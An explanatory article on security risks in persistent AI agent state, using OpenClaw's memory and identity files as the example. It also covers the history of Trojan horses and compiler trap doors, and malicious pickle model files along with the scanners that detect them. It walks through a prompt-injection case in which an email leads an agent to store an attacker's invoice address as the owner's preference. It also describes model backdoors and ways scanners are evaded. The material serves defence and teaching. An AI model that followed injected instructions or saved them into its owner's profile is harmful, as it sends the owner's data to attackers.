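# Security risks of trusted digital personas and persistent AI agent states

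## What a trusted AI assistant keeps between sessions

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by using tools, for example to send email, run commands or edit files on its owner's behalf. Personal assistants of this kind usually have persistent state, which is everything an agent keeps from one session to the next, such as notes on past events, installed extensions and a persona. A persona is the stable name, character and rules under which an assistant, or an online account, presents itself and earns trust. Persistent state makes an assistant useful over months, but it also lets an attacker leave instructions or code that take effect later, when the owner has no particular reason to be suspicious.

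The problem resembles an older one, the Trojan horse, a program that does something useful or expected but also does something harmful without its user's knowledge. A trusted persona can be the part that looks useful. Attackers have altered the files that define a genuine assistant, published counterfeit assistants, and invented people whose good reputation persuades others to accept malicious code.

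### Why a language model needs stored state

A language model ordinarily carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. Training fixes its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, and each request supplies a context, the text the model processes before it replies. The model loses this context when a session ends and starts the next session from the same weights. Any continuity has to come from software around the model, which saves material to disk and later puts some of it back into the context. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, the default character file of a widely used agent, tells the model: "Each session, you wake up fresh. These files are your memory."

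Agents need persistent memory even when they have a long context window. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) observes that a larger window improves recall within a session, but nothing automatically retains the window's contents or retrieves them in the next session.

OpenClaw is convenient to study because nearly all of its stored state is visible. It is open-source, self-hosted software first released in November 2025. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) calls it the most widely deployed personal agent of early 2026 and cites a count of more than 220,000 installations. The owner messages it through a service such as Telegram, a commercial model such as Claude or Gemini does the reasoning, and the agent has full access to the machine it runs on.

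### OpenClaw's files

OpenClaw keeps most of what shapes its agent in a folder called the workspace. Wang and colleagues sort the contents by function into identity (who the agent is and how it behaves), knowledge (what it has learned) and capability (what it can do). The table combines their scheme with the file descriptions in OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*.

| File or folder | Contents | When it enters the context | Function |
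|---|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md | Persona, tone and boundaries | Every session | Identity |
| IDENTITY.md | Name, manner and emoji | Every session | Identity |
| USER.md | The owner's preferences, relationships and current projects | Every session | Identity |
| AGENTS.md | Operating rules, including how to use memory | Every session | Identity |
| MEMORY.md | Lasting facts and decisions | Private sessions with the owner | Knowledge |
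| skills/ | Instructions, often with executable scripts | When a task calls for the skill | Capability |

An identity file is a text file that defines an agent's persona and rules, and the software loads it at every session. SOUL.md is the clearest example. Wang and colleagues also classify USER.md as identity, although a preference about where to send documents could equally be classified as knowledge. The distinction matters little to an attacker because the model receives both files as text.

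Agent memory consists of the facts, preferences and past events that an agent stores and later retrieves into its context. Besides MEMORY.md, the agent keeps a dated note for each day. A skill is an installable package that extends what the agent can do. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) divides a typical skill into descriptive metadata that helps the agent select it, instructions for the model, and resources such as scripts and templates.

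OpenClaw stores other state outside the workspace, in a separate directory that holds its settings, credentials, session transcripts and centrally managed skills. The settings determine which protections apply. According to OSV's *OpenClaw* advisory, an entry in a public database of software flaws, versions before 2026.4.20 did not adequately guard several settings against changes by the agent itself. A manipulated model with access to the owner's administrative tool could make lasting changes to the sandbox policy, which limits what the agent can access, or to the list of enabled plugins.

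Saved model state is another category. It consists of a model or running agent written to disk, for example as weights, a training checkpoint, or a session snapshot. An OpenClaw user who relies on a commercial model never has its weights. The user's machine can still contain other model files, because OpenClaw can run its memory search model locally. OpenClaw's backup tools can also create snapshots of the databases that store past sessions.

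### Retrieve, act, write

A session can be written as a short cycle. Let M be the stored state at the start and x the incoming material, such as a request from the owner together with the emails it concerns. The software retrieves part of M, the model acts on x and on what came back, and a write step produces a new state M′:

r = Retrieve(M, x)

y = Act(x, r)

M′ = Write(M, x, y)

In a later session, with new input x′, the agent's answer is

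y′ = Act(x′, Retrieve(M′, x′)).

The old input x can still affect y′, even though it does not appear in the last line, because it helped determine M′. An attacker who controls x once may therefore influence answers to requests he never sees, if the write step keeps something from x and retrieval later returns it.

OpenClaw loads the identity files at the start of a session, whatever the owner asks. Older daily notes stay on disk until the agent searches for them by similar meaning and matching words. By default, OpenClaw cuts off a startup file at 20,000 characters, and USER.md has its own limit of 4,000. A hostile line can therefore be on disk without reaching the model, either because it falls beyond the cutoff or because no search finds it.

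Information enters the agent's memory in several ways, some of which the owner may not notice. The owner can ask the agent to remember something. The agent also has standing instructions to record decisions and lessons as it works. When a conversation grows so long that OpenClaw has to summarise it, the software first runs a silent turn reminding the agent to save anything important. A scheduled process called dreaming also reviews recent material and promotes items that score well into MEMORY.md. The silent turn and dreaming are both on by default.

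Lin and colleagues add a storage phase between writing and retrieval, which is important for security because software may compress, merge or discard stored notes. If it turns a hostile note into a general lesson, the lesson can rank higher in later searches and seem more authoritative than the note did. Lin and colleagues cite one test, PASB, in which a user made a claim in one session and the agent was questioned in a new one. The stored notes sometimes stated the claim more confidently than the user had, and editing those notes reduced the agents' later reliance on the claim.

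### How one email becomes a standing preference

Prompt injection occurs when an AI system follows text in material it reads as if that text were an instruction from its user. The attacker needs no account on the agent. OpenClaw's developers warn that emails, web pages, documents and pasted logs can all carry such text, even if only the owner can message the agent. This happens because the model receives instructions and data as one stream of words and has to infer which is which.

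Suppose an owner asks her agent each week to forward supplier invoices to her bookkeeper. One morning she asks it to go through her inbox. One message looks like a routine supplier notice and mentions that her company now handles invoices through a new address, which belongs to an attacker. If the agent only repeats this claim in its summary, she can spot the mistake and it has no further effect. But if the agent treats the claim as her preference and saves it, the attacker has carried out memory poisoning, which means causing an agent to store false or hostile content that affects its later sessions.

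The default rules make USER.md a natural place for such a line. OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template* instructs the agent to write stable preferences as directives that begin with words such as "Always", "Never" or "Prefer". It also allows the agent to review and update USER.md without asking. The agent can therefore turn a tentative sentence in a stranger's email into a short command in the owner's profile.

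The following week, a genuine invoice arrives and the owner makes her usual request. Neither contains anything hostile, but OpenClaw loads USER.md, and the model follows the directive about invoices there and sends the document to the attacker. He learns the amounts and account details and can use them to demand payment himself. The same thing can happen with every later invoice until someone corrects the file, even if the original email is deleted, because the directive is now stored in USER.md.

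The agent could break the chain at several points, for example by declining to save the preference or by asking before it uses an unfamiliar address. The default rules tell it to ask before it sends anything externally that the user did not request. But they let it send requested messages freely, and a directive in her profile can pass for a request. The email and its details are invented, but in 2026 Wang, Tu and colleagues ran attacks using stored business habits and falsely trusted contacts on a live OpenClaw installation.

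### Text, code and learned behaviour

The word "state" covers text the model reads, code the computer runs, and behaviour trained into the model's weights, and an attacker gains something different from each.

Text includes identity files, memory notes and the written part of a skill. An attacker who controls a line of text can influence the model's choices, and through them any tool the agent may use. That influence is uncertain because the model may ignore the line or flag it. Malicious text is hard to detect because its wording can be ordinary. An instruction to send invoices to a certain address looks the same whether it comes from the owner or an attacker, so a scanner has little to match. A defender needs provenance (a record of where data or software came from and who changed it) and some knowledge of what the owner wanted. Checking the recipient before the agent sends anything can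 also work, even when the stored text has gone unnoticed.

Code gives the attacker more direct control. Wang, Tu and colleagues point out that scripts in a skill run on the owner's machine without the model inspecting them. Once started, a script can therefore do something other than what its description says without any further influence on the model. Plugins, which extend OpenClaw's own software, run with the same privileges as OpenClaw. Analysts can use established malware analysis methods on this code, such as reading it or running it in isolation and watching which files and network addresses it touches. The same methods matter for some saved models, because opening them can involve deserialisation, the rebuilding of a program's objects from a saved file, which in some formats can run code held in the file.

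A model's weights can hold harmful behaviour without containing any code or readable instructions. An attacker who alters a model's training can give it a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears when a particular trigger occurs. The model would work normally on almost every input. Scanning the file for malicious code would find nothing, and a matching checksum would confirm only that the file is the one its publisher released. Defenders have to test the model's behaviour on many inputs or examine its internal activity, and tests that don't include the trigger may miss the backdoor.

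These categories can occur together. A single skill may contain harmless code and malicious instructions, or the reverse, so a tool that checks only one of them can pass the package as safe. Cached state from a model's internal computation is even harder to classify. Lin and colleagues describe a study, R²ECAP, in which a system that reused such a cache sometimes reached a different decision from one that recomputed everything from the same visible text, because the cache carried information from the setting where it was made. Reading the transcript is therefore an incomplete check of a snapshot that contains such a cache.

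### Why stored content receives more trust

Text in an agent's workspace files influences the agent more than text in an email does, partly because of where it is placed. OpenClaw inserts the workspace files into the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the conversation, whereas an email arrives as material to work on. The developers' guide to SOUL.md describes that file as the high-priority instruction layer, in contrast to the user's turn. Models learn to give such instructions weight, and a persona would hardly be stable otherwise.

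Stored text also tends to lose its history. When the agent turns a message into a preference, it may drop the words "a supplier wrote that". OpenClaw's memory documentation from September 2026 specified that each entry in USER.md should include the date of observation and whether the entry was still active. The developers' current template specifies directives without dates or status, partly because the file has a character budget. The history goes in the daily notes instead. Neither format, as described, requires the agent to name the source.

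Another reason is the assumption that anyone who can edit an agent's memory files has already crossed the security boundary. OpenClaw's security policy, in a copy from early 2026, makes this assumption. It treats memory files as trusted state belonging to the operator, and it puts reports of malicious memory content that a search later returns out of scope. The assumption fits an agent less well than conventional software, where it is reasonable because a stranger who can change files in the owner's account has many other ways to do harm. Someone with no access to an agent's files can use prompt injection to induce the agent to edit them, using permissions that the owner granted for good reasons.

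OpenClaw's developers have since restricted one way untrusted material can enter memory. In the September documentation, they describe a check that keeps such material out of consolidation and promotion to long-term memory. They present the check as part of dreaming, a background process, but the agent can also edit its memory files directly during a session. They write that memory can record an approval but "does not enforce policy", and direct owners to approval settings and sandboxing for firm limits.

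### What persistence means to a malware analyst

To a malware analyst, persistence is malware's ability to keep running, or to start again, after an event that would otherwise end it, such as a restart, a logout or the deletion of the file that delivered it. On an ordinary computer, an attacker often achieves this by adding the malware to a list of programs that the operating system launches at startup, or by creating a scheduled task.

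A line in an agent's identity file is loaded at every session, much as a startup entry runs at every boot. OpenClaw also has a startup checklist, BOOT.md, which the agent follows when the software starts if the owner has enabled that feature. A subtler risk is that a hostile package could take the place of a familiar tool, because when two skills share a name, OpenClaw uses the copy in the workspace rather than the one supplied with the program.

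Stored text takes effect less reliably than a startup program, which the operating system runs every time it starts. A poisoned note has an effect only if retrieval selects it and the model then follows it, so later studies measure those steps separately. One harmless session is therefore weak evidence that the stored state is clean.

Removing harmful content from an agent's workspace can fail because copies remain elsewhere. OpenClaw's developers recommend keeping the workspace in a private Git repository, which records every change, and copying it from there when the owner moves to a new machine. The record can show when a suspicious directive first appeared, but an owner who wipes an infected computer and restores the latest copy may bring the directive back. Correcting a claim only in USER.md may also leave it in a daily note or a summary, from which the agent could write it into the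 profile again.

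## Disguised software and its detection before AI assistants

US Air Force studies described Trojan horses and related attacks in the early 1970s, when people with different security clearances had begun to share computers. The Air Force wanted to know whether a hostile user could write a program that reached data he was not cleared to see.

### Trojan horses and trap doors

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) described the Trojan horse as one of several ways to attack a shared computer, and credited the idea to D. J. Edwards, a member of the study's panel from the National Security Agency. The attacker offers a system's operators a program so useful that they run it even though they did not produce it. Anderson's ideal program for this was a text editor, which has to open its users' files and can then copy them to a place the attacker can read. The editor runs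 with its user's permissions, so the attack needs no flaw in the access controls. Anderson therefore saw the attack as aimed at an organisation's procedures for deciding what to install.

The study also describes an early attack on saved state. One operating system let users save a running program as a checkpoint file and restart it later. Users controlled this file, so they could edit it to make the restarted program use different data. In an earlier version of the system, this could give a user control of the whole machine.

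Paul Karger and Roger Schell tested such ideas on Multics, a Honeywell time-sharing system that was unusually secure for its time. *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002) reprints their 1974 Air Force report with a commentary. They had planted a trap door, then the term for a backdoor hidden in code, in a routine that checked device names. If a caller supplied a particular 72-bit key, the routine copied a word of memory between two addresses of the caller's choice, with the privileges of the system's core. Without the key, it worked normally. They estimated that the job took 18 hours of labour and $80 of computer time.

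They changed the compiled program but not its source code, so no printed listing showed the alteration. They also reset the file's modification date, because staff checked those dates for unauthorised changes. They had first put the trap door in a different routine, but moved it when they noticed that a coming release would recompile that routine and erase the trap door.

Another planted change, deliberately made harmless, reached customers' computers through Honeywell's own distribution, including one at the Pentagon. The 1974 report hinted at its existence, but nobody found it until about a year after publication, when it returned an odd error during a security audit at General Motors.

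### Thompson's compiler

Programmers write source code, and a compiler translates it into an executable that the computer runs. Recompiling Multics from clean source would have removed Karger and Schell's trap door, but their report also described a kind that could survive recompilation. The Multics compiler was written in the language it compiled, so an older version compiled each new one. A trap door in the compiler could insert hidden code whenever the compiler translated part of the operating system, and could copy itself into each new version of the compiler.

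Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, built such a compiler and described it in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). He began with the puzzle of writing a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. Such programs exist and can carry any amount of additional code.

He then showed that a compiler's executable can contain information that is no longer in its source. Suppose a programmer wants the C compiler to accept the symbol \v for a vertical tab. The first time, she has to write the tab's character code, 11, in the compiler's source. After compiling and installing that version, she can replace the number with \v itself, because the installed compiler already translates \v to 11. Every later executable still contains the number, although the source no longer does.

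The attack combines these two effects:

1. Thompson adds a rule to the compiler's source. When the compiler recognises the source of the Unix login program, it produces a version that accepts the correct password and also one that Thompson knows.
2. He adds a rule for the compiler's own source. When the compiler recognises that source, it inserts both rules into the new compiler, using the self-reproducing technique.
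3. He compiles the altered source with the ordinary compiler and installs the result as the official version.
4. He deletes both rules from the source.
5. Whenever anyone compiles the clean source with the installed compiler, the new compiler contains both rules again.

A reviewer who reads the source code of the login program and the compiler finds no malicious code because the source contains none. The review would be sound if the executables matched the source, but the only evidence that they match comes from the compiler that Thompson altered. Inspecting the executables directly may not help either. Wheeler (2009) reports in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that Thompson also subverted the disassembler, the tool that turns an executable back into readable instructions.

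Accounts differ on whether anyone detected the attack during the trial at Bell Labs. Wheeler writes that Thompson used the compiler successfully against another group there and that nobody detected it. *Trusting Trust*, a weaker source consisting of personal notes on the web, describes a colleague who noticed that the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself. If the notes are right, a small bug exposed an attack that source review could not have exposed.

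### Wheeler's reply

Wheeler's method, diverse double-compiling, uses a separate compiler to test whether an executable corresponds to its published source. Let A be the compiler executable under test, a its source, p the source of the older compiler that supposedly produced A, and T a trusted compiler from elsewhere. Write C(s, c) for the result of compiling source s with compiler c. The tester compiles twice:

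B₁ = C(p, T)

B₂ = C(a, B₁)

and then checks whether B₂ and A are identical, bit for bit. Often a compiler has compiled its own source, in which case p and a are the same.

T and the original older compiler will almost certainly translate p into different machine code. But both translations implement the same program, so they should give the same output for the same input, just as two differently built calculators both show 4 for 2 + 2. Here the input is a and the output is a compiler, so the two resulting compiler files should be identical. If A contains hidden rules that are absent from a, B₂ will lack them and the comparison will fail, unless T inserts the same rules.

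The conclusion holds only if the tester has good reason to believe that T, the computers and the comparison program contain nothing that would alter this test, although T may be slow or have unrelated faults. T must also interpret the language of p as p requires, including any unofficial extensions. Finally, the compiler that p describes must be deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input. A timestamp in the output would break the match.

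A match is therefore much more informative than a mismatch, which can have an innocent cause. Wheeler recommends first trying to reproduce A by the process that supposedly created it, though he found that this often fails because organisations have not recorded all the necessary settings. A match shows only that the executable corresponds to the source, so someone still has to read the source for malicious code. That reading is then evidence about the program people run.

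Wheeler gave a formal proof and demonstrated the method on four compilers, including GCC, a large compiler used in industry, and a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler. To escape detection, an attacker has to corrupt both the compiler under test and every independent test of it. Users still have to trust some software, but they no longer rely on a single chain of executables.

### Cohen's theorem

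Comparing two files bit by bit is easy, but judging from a program's code what it will do is much harder. Fred Cohen, who studied computer viruses in the 1980s, proved that no general method can do this perfectly. A virus is a program that inserts copies of itself into other programs. *Computer Viruses*, a paper on their prevention and treatment, classes them as a form of Trojan horse.

Cohen's argument works by contradiction. Suppose a detector D examines any program, always finishes, and always answers correctly whether the program is a virus. Now write a program P that runs D on P's own code and then does the opposite of what D predicts:

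- If D answers "virus", P stops without copying itself.
- If D answers "not a virus", P copies itself into another program.

If D says P is a virus, P does not spread, so D has raised a false alarm. If D says P is not a virus, P spreads, so D has missed a virus. D is wrong either way, which contradicts the assumption that it is always right. P can obtain its own code by the technique Thompson used for his self-reproducing program.

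The theorem rules out only a detector that is correct about every possible program. A detector can catch every virus if false alarms are acceptable, for example by rejecting every program that is not on an approved list. It can avoid nearly all false alarms by flagging only viruses that analysts have already studied, but it will then miss new ones. It can also return "unknown" and pass the file to a person. The theorem does not give an error rate for the files that people actually receive, so a detector could be right about almost all of them.

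### Forms of masquerading

Masquerading means making malicious software look legitimate through its name, location, signature, icon or behaviour. The usual reference is technique T1036 in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods kept by MITRE, a US non-profit. ATT&CK has been at version 20 since 13 October 2026 (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). It lists T1036 under Stealth, a category MITRE introduced in April when it split Defense Evasion.

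The simplest disguise is a false name or location. An attacker can name a file after a familiar program or put it in a folder where people expect system files. MITRE's *Masquerading* (2017), as revised in May 2026, gives the example of DynoWiper, a destructive program with file names such as schtask.exe, which is almost the name of a Windows scheduling tool. Another program, GlassWorm, posed as extensions for a popular code editor, and counterfeit AI applications similarly pose as real ones. MITRE's *Masquerading* (2020) describes how attackers also give false names and descriptions to scheduled tasks and background services. Such a name can help malware keep its means of restarting, because an administrator who reviews the list may mistake the entry for routine maintenance.

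An attacker can disguise malware by attaching a code signature copied from a genuine program. A code signature is cryptographic data that identifies a program's publisher and shows whether the file has changed since the publisher signed it. The copied signature fails a proper check, but MITRE's *Masquerading* warns that it may still make the program look more legitimate to users and that some security tools handle it incorrectly. Malware with a valid signature passes the check, so ATT&CK covers it under a different technique.

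A disguised file can be a genuine system tool under a new name. The Russian group Ember Bear renamed ProcDump, a Microsoft utility that copies a program's memory, using names such as dump64.exe. An alert triggered by the name "procdump" would not fire. MITRE therefore recommends controlling such tools by attributes other than their file names.

Disguised file types exploit the assumption that pictures and documents are safe. An attacker can change a file's extension, icon or header (the bytes at the start that identify its format). HeartCrypt, a tool for concealing malware, puts a bitmap image header in front of an encoded malicious program, according to MITRE's *Masquerading* (2023). A polyglot file is valid in more than one format, so its effect depends on which application opens it. StrelaStealer, which steals email credentials, has arrived as a file that is both a web page and a Windows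 program library.

Some disguised software also imitates the behaviour of legitimate programs. NativeZone showed a message box that seemed to come from a Ukrainian document management system. In a campaign that Google described in June 2025, callers persuaded employees to authorise a modified version of Salesforce's Data Loader, a tool for moving business records. Anderson's text editor worked in much the same way, since people have little reason to investigate a program that does what they expect.

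### What detectors compare, and how they fail

Every detection method compares a program with something, and an attacker can try to change either side of the comparison.

**Known patterns and hashes.** A hash is a short fingerprint computed from all the bytes of a file. A scanner can compare it with the hashes of known malware with very little computation and almost no false alarms. Changing one byte changes the hash, so scanners also look for characteristic fragments, which the industry calls signatures (unrelated to code signing). Wheeler cites Cohen's observation that viruses can mutate as they spread, so no list of patterns can match every malicious program without also matching harmless ones. Researchers have built scanners that recognise known patterns behind common forms of obfuscation, but these still miss new patterns and new ways of hiding old ones.

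A scanner can detect some disguised files by comparing a file's extension with its header, or its name on disk with the original name recorded inside it. For example, a file called photo.jpg that starts with the header of a Windows program is suspicious. MITRE advises looking for such a mismatch followed by another event, such as the file running or registering itself as a service. The method fails when the attacker makes the details agree. The Mac malware XCSSET copies the icon of a genuine application such as Safari and edits its own metadata to match. Honest developers also create mismatches through carelessness, which leads to false alarms.

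When a publisher signs a program, it computes the file's hash and signs the hash with a private key. The user's computer recomputes the hash, verifies the signature with the matching public key, and checks that a recognised authority has certified the key's owner. These checks detect tampering after signing and signatures copied from other files, because the hashes don't match. A valid signature shows who controlled the key, but not whether the program is safe. MITRE's *Subvert Trust Controls* (2020) notes that attackers may create, acquire or steal the certificates they use. Malware signed with these certificates can run under a policy that allows only signed code. If an attacker adds hidden code before the publisher signs the program, the publisher will sign the malicious version.

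Reputation systems judge a file by its history, such as how many computers have run it, how long it has existed and whether its publisher or download site has caused trouble before. This works against malware that changes with every victim, since each copy is rare and new. But legitimate software is also rare and new when it is released, and a small developer may never build much history. An attacker can also gain a good reputation by taking over a respected source or by behaving well for a while. Honeywell's customers would have had no reason to distrust the update that carried Karger and Schell's planted change, since it came from the manufacturer.

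In **static analysis**, a tool or a person examines code without running it. Wheeler describes heuristics that look for built-in passwords, unexpected network functions, or date checks that might set off a time bomb. Such analysis can find malicious code that matches no listed pattern, and similar methods now scan agent skills. But many tools look for common accidental mistakes, which a deliberate attacker need not make. The attacker can also run the same tools on the program and revise it until they find nothing. If the code is encrypted, the analyst may see only the routine that decrypts it.

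A sandbox lets an analyst run a program in isolation and record what it does. Encryption is less of an obstacle here because the program has to decrypt its code to use it. But the analyst sees only what happens during the test. Attackers often make the payload, the part that does what they want, wait for a trigger condition, such as a certain date or signs that the program is on a real person's computer. A well-chosen trigger can be impossible to find by trial and error. Karger and Schell's 72-bit key had about 4.7 × 10²¹ possible values, and a tester who tried a billion each second would need some 150,000 years to try them all.

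**Behaviour monitoring.** Software can instead monitor programs on users' computers and compare their actions with normal activity or known attack sequences. It may therefore detect a payload that stayed inactive in the sandbox, although the harm may already have begun. Legitimate programs also perform many of the actions that malware needs. For example, an editor opens private files and a compiler creates executables. Anderson remarked that an operating system generally cannot determine a programmer's intent from a sequence of actions. Karger and Schell add that a skilled attacker rehearses on a duplicate machine, as they did, so that the monitor at the real target records only one anomaly. The attacker may then erase the evidence before anyone reads it.

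### Why most alarms can be false

Even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if malicious files are rare. Suppose a company scans one million files, 100 of which are malicious. If its detector catches 99% of malicious files and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean ones, it will flag 99 malicious files and about 1,000 clean ones.

True alarms: 100 × 0.99 = 99

False alarms: 999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

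Share of alarms that are right: 99 / (99 + 1,000) ≈ 9%

About ten of every eleven alarms are for clean files, because clean files outnumber malicious ones by almost ten thousand to one and 0.1% of them trigger an alarm. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would leave the share of correct alarms at about 9%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would raise that share to about 50%.

The detector is still useful because it reduces a million files to about 1,100 while keeping 99 of the 100 malicious ones. Analysts can then apply a slower check that relies on different evidence. If that check had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first detector's, about 98 malicious files and one clean file would remain. In practice the mistakes often overlap. A legitimate installer that compresses its code and contacts an unfamiliar server may look suspicious both in static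 analysis and in a sandbox. The 99% detection rate is also an average over a particular collection of malware, and it may not apply to malware that an attacker has tested against the detector before release.

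## Malicious code in saved model files and agent checkpoints, 2020 to 2026

A model file consists mostly of numbers, so people tend to download it with less caution than they would a program. Attackers can exploit this in several ways. Some file formats run code when a user opens the file. The weights can also contain a conventional malicious program, though other software has to extract and run it. The model itself may have a backdoor introduced during training. Software that saves an agent's sessions to disk has also had flaws that let a saved file run code.

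### How a pickle file runs code

Pickle is Python's built-in way of writing objects to a file and rebuilding them later. It can handle almost any Python object, including objects that Python can rebuild only by calling a function. A pickle file is therefore a sequence of instructions for a small interpreter, which works roughly as follows:

1. An import instruction fetches a function by name from a Python library, for example one that rebuilds an array of numbers.
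2. Other instructions supply the function's arguments.
3. An invocation instruction calls the function and keeps the result.
4. A stop instruction hands the finished object to the program that opened the file.

An attacker can name a different function in step 1, such as one that passes a command to the operating system. That function then runs during loading, with the permissions of whoever opened the file, and the rest of the file can still produce a working model. The Python documentation's *pickle* page warns, "Only unpickle data you trust."

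PyTorch, a widely used machine learning framework, stores models as pickle data inside an archive. Safer formats exist, but pickle remains common on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular repositories created there between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle-based models in 929 of them (9.3%). The publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular of these models was downloaded 7.2 million times a month.

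### Malicious models on Hugging Face

In early 2024 the security company JFrog reported finding about 100 models on Hugging Face with harmful payloads. Its *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* describes one from a new user called baller423. Loading the model opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's computer that lets the attacker run commands on it. JFrog's analysts connected to the attacker's server from a decoy computer stocked with fake credentials, but the connection ended after a day without anyone sending a command.

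The attacker may have been a researcher. The server's address belonged to a South Korean research network, and a later model with the same payload carried a warning not to download it. JFrog acknowledged that most "malicious" payloads on the site were researchers' attempts to demonstrate code execution, for example by opening the calculator. Ars Technica's *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* (2024) reported that most of the roughly 100 models appeared to be harmless demonstrations and about ten were truly malicious.

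In February 2025 another security company, ReversingLabs, described two models that Hugging Face's scanner, PickleScan, had failed to flag. ReversingLabs called the technique nullifAI. Each pickle file began with a reverse shell, followed shortly by an error that made the file invalid. PickleScan checked that a file was valid before looking for dangerous functions, but Python executes each instruction as it reads it, so the reverse shell ran before Python reached the error.

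ReversingLabs confirmed this with two harmless test files that differed by one byte. Both wrote a text file to disk when loaded, but PickleScan warned about the valid file and reported only an error for the broken one. The original attackers used an unusual compression format that PyTorch's standard loading function can't open, so a victim would have had to unpack the files some other way. This supports ReversingLabs' impression that someone was testing a method. Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours of the report and changed PickleScan to detect threats in broken files.

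More recent scans have found a few models that look like real attacks. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, scanned 145,000 models that users uploaded to three sites between 25 March and 5 May 2026. They found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face, but described only two as real-world malware. One posed as a version of Qwen2, a Chinese language model. Its file was 10.2 kB, although the weights should have taken up about 300 MB, and it opened a reverse shell. It had 108 downloads in the three days before their system flagged it, some of which may have come from automated scanners. By 19 August they had scanned another 224,164 models on Hugging Face and found 105 more malicious ones, again including two that they considered real-world malware.

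### What model-file scanners catch

Hugging Face now runs PickleScan alongside two commercial model scanners and antivirus tools. Many model scanners compare the functions that a pickle file imports with lists of forbidden or permitted functions. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) points out that such lists are inherently incomplete because Python and its libraries offer many ways to run code.

The same function can also be harmless in one file and dangerous in another. The function getattr retrieves a named part of an object. An attacker can use it to reach a dangerous function, for example, but YOLO, a popular family of image recognition models, uses it to rebuild parts of the model. Qin and colleagues inspected by hand the 21 files in their survey that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe". They found nothing malicious, and most of the files were YOLO models.

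Two new scanners check more than function names. Qin and colleagues' DITTO steps through a file's instructions but substitutes symbols for the results of risky calls, so those calls never run. It discards routine steps and passes the rest to a language model to check whether they look like normal reconstruction. Ali and Case's ModelShield instead loads and runs the model in an isolated process. It records the model's requests to the operating system and looks for harmful sequences, such as reading a private key and then sending data of a similar size to an outside server.

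The table gives the share of malicious files each scanner missed and the share of clean files it wrongly flagged. The rates for Ali and Case come from their counts.

| Scanner | Missed, Qin and colleagues | False alarms, Qin and colleagues | Missed, Ali and Case | False alarms, Ali and Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 8.4% | 4.9% | 10.7% | 6.3% |
| PickleScan | 0% | 28.7% | 6.0% | 6.3% |
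| Fickling | 1.2% | 99.5% | 97.6% | 100% |
| ModelAudit | Not tested | Not tested | 2.4% | 36.1% |
| DITTO | 0% | 0.7% | Not tested | Not tested |
| ModelShield | Not tested | Not tested | 44.0% | 0% |

Qin and colleagues used 959 clean and 92 malicious files, and calculated the rates only for files that a scanner could analyse. ModelScan failed to analyse 21% of the files. Ali and Case used 252 clean and 84 malicious files from an earlier study, all of which Qin and colleagues also included after correcting one label. The large difference in Fickling's miss rate is therefore hard to attribute to the choice of files. It probably comes from the version of the program and how each team ran it or interpreted its output, so a scanner's published error rate may not apply to another installation.

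ModelShield's 44% miss rate partly reflects a different definition of malicious. Of the 37 files it missed, 23 ran without doing anything harmful, and most of those only printed text. Another nine needed Windows or other software that the test computer lacked. An attacker could evade the scanner in the same way, by writing a payload that needs software the scanner doesn't have, or could make the payload wait for an input that the scanner never supplies.

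Ali and Case also report that ModelScan caught 29% of the 41 malicious models from their large scan, PickleScan 56%, Fickling 80% and ModelAudit 93%. But ModelShield had selected those 41 models, so the comparison excludes any malicious models that ModelShield missed. For a fairer check, the researchers ran all the static scanners on 10,000 of the models. The scanners together flagged 565, and manual inspection confirmed 8 of these (1.4%) as malicious. Such a low share is expected when malicious files are so rare. ModelShield detected 5 of the 8.

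On the same 10,000 models, even DITTO's 0.7% false-alarm rate would mean about 70 false alarms alongside at most 8 correct ones. Its accuracy also depends on the language model it uses. When Qin and colleagues switched from DeepSeek-V4-Flash to GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, but it made no errors with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite. Because the language model reads text that an attacker may have written, the scanner is exposed to prompt injection. DITTO withstood a preliminary prompt-injection test, but the researchers acknowledge that a more sophisticated attempt might succeed.

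Users can avoid some of this uncertainty with a restricted loader, which refuses to call any function outside a permitted list. PyTorch now uses one by default. Restricted loaders also reject some legitimate models. PickleBall, a research loader, rejected 51 of 252 clean models. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) reported attacks that evaded both PyTorch's restricted loader and ten scanners.

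### What safetensors removes and what it leaves

Hugging Face created the safetensors format to store model weights without a way to run code. A safetensors file has a header that describes and locates each array of numbers, followed by the numbers. The format has no instructions for importing or calling functions, so a loader only has to read and copy data. An attacker would need a bug in the loader to run code from such a file.

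Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), an independent audit of the safetensors software, found no high-severity flaws. It did find that an attacker could append arbitrary data to a safetensors file without making it invalid, and so create a polyglot (a file that is valid in more than one format). Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) reports that the format became a project of that foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, in April 2026, so responsibility for it no longer rests with one company.

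A model usually comes with other files, however, and safetensors protects only the weights. In 2026 researchers disclosed a flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, that let one field in a model's configuration file run an attacker's code. The attack worked even if the user had chosen safetensors weights and told the library not to trust remote code, but only if they had installed an optional package called kernels. Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* traces the flaw to a version released on 29 August 2025. Hugging Face released the fixed version, 5.3.0, on 4 March 2026.

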